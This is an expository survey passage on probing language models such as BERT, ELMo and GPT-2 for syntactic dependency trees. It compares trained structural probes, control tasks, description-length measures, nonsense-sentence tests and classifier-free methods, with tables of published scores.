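Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the main classifier probe for trees. Their structural probe learns a matrix B that turns each word's hidden state into a new vector. It aims to make the squared distance between two words' vectors equal to the number of links between the words in the dependency tree:

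d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of words i and j in one layer. Training adjusts B to reduce the average gap between this number and the true number of links, over all pairs of words in the annotated sentences. To parse a new sentence, the researcher computes every distance and takes the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. (The probe predicts distances rather than classes, but it learns from annotated trees as a classifier does.)

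The tree for *She flew the kite* is a line from *She* to *flew* to *kite* to *the*. Suppose the hidden states are (0, 0, 0, 3) for *She*, (1, 0, 0, 0) for *flew*, (1, 1, 0, 0) for *kite* and (1, 1, 1, 4) for *the*. The first three numbers encode the tree, and the fourth might record how common the word is.

| Pair | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance without the fourth number | Squared distance with it |
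|---|---|---|---|
| She, flew | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| flew, kite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| kite, the | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| She, kite | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| flew, the | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| She, the | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A matrix B that deletes the fourth number recovers the whole tree. The raw distances give two correct links and one wrong link, between *She* and *the*.

For BERT-base, B can contain up to about 590,000 weights (768 × 768). Hewitt and Manning found no gain in accuracy from giving the new vectors more than 64 or 128 dimensions, so the information about trees seems to occupy a small part of the hidden state. They also trained a matrix to predict each word's depth in the tree. For BERT-base, the word with the smallest predicted depth was the correct root in 88.0% of sentences, whereas perturbed masking usually takes the root from the annotation.

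### The scores side by side

The table compares the structural probe's UUAS with the classifier-free scores from earlier tests. All scores are percentages. ELMo is a recurrent language model that came out shortly before BERT.

| Method | Model | Test sentences | UUAS | Linking neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | BERT-large | *Wall Street Journal* | 82.5 | 48.9 |
| Structural probe | BERT-base | *Wall Street Journal* | 79.8 | 48.9 |
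| Structural probe | Random recurrent layer over ELMo's word vectors | *Wall Street Journal* | 59.8 | 48.9 |
| Perturbed masking | BERT-base | Parallel treebank | 52.1 | 39.9 |
| Conditional mutual information | BERT-base | 200 longer *Wall Street Journal* sentences | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| CPMI | BERT-base | *Wall Street Journal* | 46 | 49 |

The comparison between the structural probe and CPMI is the cleanest because both tests use Stanford Dependencies and newspaper text, and a baseline that links neighbouring words gets the same score in both. The probe finds about 34 percentage points more of the links than CPMI.

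Perturbed masking is harder to compare with the structural probe. It was tested on Universal Dependencies, with the correct root supplied and crossing links banned, while the structural probe gets neither kind of help. Comparing each method with its own neighbour baseline corrects for some of the difference between the treebanks. Perturbed masking beats its baseline by 12 points, and the structural probe beats its own by 31.

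From its training trees, the structural probe also learns the annotators' conventions, such as whether prepositions govern their nouns. BERT never saw any annotation scheme, so some of the probe's lead comes from knowing the treebank. Conventions probably don't explain most of the lead, since changing the treatment of prepositions and possessive markers would remove at most about a quarter of the disagreements between perturbed masking and the treebank used to evaluate it.

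A trained probe can also score well on a poor model. With the random recurrent layer, the structural probe scores 59.8, higher than any classifier-free method in the table scores with BERT. Hewitt and Manning report that most of its correct departures from the neighbour chain were simple. Perturbed masking with an untrained BERT scores only 10.2% UAS, about the level of random trees. The choice of baseline therefore affects which method looks better. Training BERT raises perturbed masking's score by 31.5 UAS points, while the structural probe scores 20 UUAS points higher with BERT-base than with the random recurrent layer. These measures differ, and improving from random trees to neighbour links is presumably the easy part.

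### Measuring what the probe memorises

A probe with so many weights might memorise facts about individual words. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how easily it can do so. The control task for part-of-speech tagging assigns each word one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. *Flight* might always be an adverb, for example. A language model can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

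They also made a control task for governing words, in which each vocabulary word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. All the probes below read ELMo's first layer, and the numbers are percentages:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
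| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Governing word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Governing word, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the large hidden layer improves accuracy by 0.1 points but makes it much easier for the probe to memorise. Shrinking the layer restores most of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting, didn't reliably help. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7 but barely changed that of the hidden-layer probes.

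The results for governing words are more worrying for extracting trees. Even the bilinear probe, the simplest for this task, learned the random attachments with 82.4% accuracy. Its 89.0% accuracy on the real attachments is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how much of the tree is in ELMo. The structural probe has a different design, so these figures don't measure its selectivity.

Because selectivity depends so much on the probe's settings, a researcher has to search for good ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) avoids the search by measuring how many bits it takes to communicate the labels. Suppose two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a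 probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for 0.99.

The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message has to include the information needed to learn one. In the online version, the sender transmits the tags in growing batches. The first batch, 0.1% of the data, takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits per tag. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on it, use them to encode and decode the next batch, and retrain on everything sent so far. If a probe needs many examples to learn the task, the early batches take more bits, even if the probe ends up accurate.

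Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and Hewitt and Liang's random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. The lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because each word has only one random tag, while a word like *play* can be a noun or a verb. Description length still distinguishes the two, since the random tags take nearly twice as many bits. In layer 1 they take more than five times as many, although the accuracies differ by less than six points. Another version of the method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gives similar lengths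 for layer 1 (85 for real tags and 470 for random ones). The lengths were also stable across ten probe settings, unlike the accuracies.

These safeguards sometimes give conflicting results. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe is slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but its selectivity is higher on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Voita and Titov's code for the real tags is shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2. It remains unclear which layer represents parts of speech better, and the answer may depend on the definition of "better".

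### Testing with nonsense

A control task can show that a probe isn't memorising words, but the probe might still guess syntactic links from the words' meanings. A probe that has learned that people fly kites can link *flew* to *kite* without using any grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed such clues by replacing words in an English treebank with invented ones, as in *I povicated your briticists very much*. The endings and word order still show the structure, so the correct tree doesn't change.

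"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax? Experiments with Jabberwocky Probing" tests the structural probe and the perceptron probe on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Both probes were trained on ordinary sentences and tested on sentences containing invented words. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of matrix as the structural probe, but it is trained to get the spanning tree right instead of the distance between every pair of words. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than with a baseline that combines context-free word vectors with information about position.

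The structural probe's score was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. The baseline was a fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the most common links in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score dropped to 0.580, just below the 0.584 for linking neighbouring words.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The probes could be at fault because they learned from sentences where meaning was a useful clue, and a fairer test would also train them on invented words. The strange input could also be a cause. BERT has to build *povicated* from pieces it has rarely or never seen together, which could disrupt its hidden states before any probe reads them.

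Real words in meaningless combinations avoid this second problem. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2024) replaced content words with others that occur in the same grammatical context, so that *She flew the kite* might become *She drank the ladder*. For a probe that predicts directed trees, English UAS fell by only 3.8 points with multilingual BERT (from 74.2 to 70.4) and by 5.5 with mGPT, a multilingual causal model. The largest fall was 12.6 points, for mGPT in Arabic. Annotators judged about 78% of the English sentences they checked to be grammatical, so the English drops may partly reflect ungrammatical sentences.

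The two studies use different probes and models, so the invented words may not account for the whole gap between 15.4 and about 4 points. Still, these probes seem to recover most of the same information even when the words don't make sense together.

The same sentences would also work for testing attention or impact matrices, since the reference trees are already available. CPMI would probably do badly because it measures the associations between particular words that the substitutions destroy.

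### What "parameter-free" leaves in

Classifier-free probes have no weights in which to memorise anything, so a control task has nothing to detect. Knowledge of the answer can still enter through the researcher's choices. The table shows how much some of the choices described earlier change the score:

| What the researcher supplies | Example | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for choosing heads or layers | 20 GPT2 heads chosen with annotated trees, instead of a ranking without them | 11.3 points of F1 |
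| The correct root | One guaranteed attachment in a 21-word sentence | 4.8 points of UAS |
| A ban on crossing links | Eisner's algorithm instead of Chu-Liu/Edmonds, with perturbed masking | 8.5 points of UAS |
| A preference for right-branching trees | Trees from BERT-base's attention | 9.9 points of F1 |
| The measure of distance | Dist instead of Prob, with perturbed masking | 7.6 points of UAS |

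Perturbed masking beats the next-word chain by 6.7 points of UAS on the same treebank. Either allowing crossing links or using Prob would eliminate that lead. For protein models, using ten known structures to choose ten attention heads gives nearly three times the precision of averaging all the heads.

Description length suggests a way to account for the influence of labels. Kim and colleagues chose the best of 348 settings for BERT-base, and specifying that choice takes log₂ 348, or about 8.4 bits. A structural probe for the same model has 49,152 weights even when its output has only 64 dimensions. The treebank's labels can therefore influence the choice of a head far less than they can influence a trained matrix, though still enough to matter when there are few examples.

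This count leaves out what the researcher already knew. A right-branching preference needs no bits from the treebank, because its designer knows that English branches right. The choices to split phrases in two and to treat a large impact as evidence of a grammatical link need none either. No statistical control measures such assumptions directly. At best, researchers can run the method with and without them, as Kim and colleagues did with the right-branching preference, and on languages where they don't hold.

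### Structure the model doesn't use, and structure the probe can't read

The two kinds of probe tend to fail in different ways. A classifier is trained to use anything in the hidden states that correlates with the annotation, so it can pick up information that later layers ignore. A classifier-free probe measures only what its formula defines, so it may miss information encoded in another form.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) compared trained structural probes with a classifier-free probe on the same hidden states, taken from layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. The classifier-free probe built trees from the raw distances between hidden states, without the structural probe's learned matrix B. Overall, it found far fewer correct links than the trained probes, so the hidden states contain the trees, but raw distance is a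 poor way to read them.

The advantage of training disappeared in some cases. For words whose governing word was ten levels down in the tree, the trained probes were about as inaccurate as raw distances. Both methods also did equally well on adjacent subjects and verbs inside an embedded clause.

The trained probes rely heavily on how close words are, a weakness usually associated with the classifier-free methods. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested this with 80,000 constructed sentences. Putting three words between the subject and verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, the probe tended to link the verb to *cat* as well as to *mouse*, and most of its parses were wrong. Probes made fewer of these errors on BERT-large than on the causal models. The researchers suggest that training data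 dominated by links between neighbouring words biased the probes. They also suggest that the models may not encode every tree correctly, or may do so in a form that a linear probe distorts.

The probe's errors also differ from those one would expect of the language models. The probe did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. Earlier studies that Diego-Simón and colleagues cite found that language models are more confident about the verb then, since both nouns take the same verb form. Because the probe did worse where the models do well, it may not be picking up the information they use to choose the verb.

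Word predictability had little effect on the trained probes' performance, although they did worse on nonsense sentences. These results are compatible because a surprising word in ordinary text is still a familiar word in a sentence that makes sense.

Nor do bigger models get higher scores. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted structural probes with 64 dimensions to five models, and these were the best UUAS scores on their development sentences:

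| Model | Type | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Bidirectional | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | Causal | 78.3 |
| GPT-2-base | Causal | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | Masked | 76.2 |

GPT-J has more than 50 times as many parameters as BERT-base, and ModernBERT is a recent redesign of BERT, yet both score lower than BERT-base. Perhaps BERT happens to store trees in a form that suits a linear probe. Vigneaux and colleagues say nobody has yet proved that the model uses the encoding these probes detect.

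Classifier-free probes miss information more often than classifier probes do. For example, perturbed masking links determiners to their nouns far less accurately than some single attention heads do. The algorithm that builds the tree can also lose information, as MART did with Niu and colleagues' distances.

A high score from a trained classifier is weak evidence that the model uses trees. Failure is more informative. If the classifier fails even with plenty of annotated data, as it did with the RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences, the model probably doesn't encode trees in a linear, easily read form. With a classifier-free probe, success is more informative, and a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks trees. If the probe clearly beats the trivial trees without labels or helpful assumptions, the model itself must have organised some of its information as trees.

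Perturbation methods also don't establish whether a model uses grammatical structure. CPMI shows that the model uses one word to predict another, but not that it uses a grammatical link between them. Testing that requires intervening on the link or on the part of the model that carries it, for example by removing an attention head.

### Whether the scores predict performance on grammar tests

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that a trained probe's accuracy on syntax trees doesn't predict how well a model does on BLiMP. Manning co-wrote the paper six years after co-writing the original structural probe paper.

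For the structural probe, models with a UUAS ten points higher scored only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, and the relationship wasn't significant (p = 0.12). For a probe trained to pick each word's governing word, the slope was zero. With 32 models, a weak relationship could go unnoticed, but a strong one should have shown up.

The researchers warn that the one exception, agreement between words like *herself* and the words they refer to, is probably spurious. They also trained a control probe to recover similarities between word meanings, which have no connection to syntax, and its accuracy predicted scores on irregular word forms, one of BLiMP's 13 types of rule. A syntactic probe could therefore also predict scores on one type by coincidence.

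Averages over whole trees might hide a real connection between the probe's success and the model's, so the researchers also looked at the one link that matters for each test, such as the link between subject and verb in a test of agreement. They did this for four of the hardest of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs. In three of the four, for most models, the probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40% to 60% of the time, which is about what chance would give. Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the sentences they judged correctly.

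*Derivational Probing* (2025) found contrary evidence in BERT by training structural probes on successive layers to see where each part of the syntax tree forms. It assigns each part an expected layer, which is the average of the layers weighted by how much accuracy (UUAS) improves at each. If UUAS rises only at layers 3 and 5, by 0.2 each time, the expected layer is 4. Phrases such as the subject and object formed in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents.

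The researchers then tested subject-verb agreement in sentences like *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes*. They report that the layer at which the main links formed was related to whether BERT preferred the correct verb, even when the final tree was right. This suggests that the final tree's accuracy may be the wrong measure to correlate with behaviour. But BERT-base got 984 of the 1,000 sentences right, so for that model the comparison depends on 16 failures.

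*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested only trained probes. The nearest equivalent for attention is Aoyama and Wilcox's work on small causal models. They found that specialised heads appeared shortly before BLiMP scores jumped, and that suppressing those heads lowered the scores. Because it includes an intervention, this is better evidence than a correlation between fully trained models, but it doesn't show that large models can be ranked by how specialised their heads are.

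CPMI has done poorly on related tests. Its trees stopped improving long before BERT's predictions did, and explicit training on syntax trees barely changed the trees CPMI produced. In Taktasheva and colleagues' experiments, shuffling words lowered the probability that models gave to a sentence but left the trees from attention and impact matrices mostly intact.

Repeating the 32-model test with perturbed masking would be difficult because 21 of the models are causal and only seven are encoders that read the whole sentence at once. Three of these seven are versions of ELECTRA, which learns to spot replaced words instead of filling in masks. A better design would compare many copies of BERT trained from different random starting points, or checkpoints from a single training run, to test whether those with better trees also do better on BLiMP.

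The gap between probing and behaviour also appears across the literature. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 probing studies report recovering syntactic information, though they note that publication bias may have raised this figure. The success rate differs little between types of grammar, whereas median behavioural scores on BLiMP are above 85% for agreement but below 75% for rules such as those on where a question word can move from. If probing success tracked ability, it should vary in a similar way.

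The review also classifies 81% of the work as purely observational and the other 19% as intervening on the model. Probing studies of bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, which Graichen and colleagues link to Belinkov's critique of classifier probes. Reading attention weights doesn't require a trained classifier, but it is also purely observational.

### Which method suits which question

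| Question | Suitable method | Required control |
|---|---|---|
| Do the hidden states contain trees in an easily readable form? | Structural probe | The same probe on an untrained model, a control task or description length, and nonsense sentences |
| Does a head follow one particular relation? | Most-attended word | The best fixed distance for that relation, with the head chosen on separate sentences |
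| Which words does a prediction depend on? | CPMI or an impact matrix | A different way of removing words, and some words removed in groups to detect redundancy |
| Has the model organised text into phrases without seeing any trees? | Perturbation of whole spans | Left- and right-branching trees, and the same algorithm on an untrained model |
| Can one parse a language that has no treebank? | A classifier-free probe with settings fixed in other languages | A small hand-annotated sample and trivial trees |
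| Does the model use a grammatical link? | Intervention on heads, hidden states or attention | Interventions of the same size elsewhere, and a test of grammatical behaviour |
| Does one model know more grammar than another? | Grammar tests such as BLiMP | Results for each type of rule, since an average can hide weaknesses |
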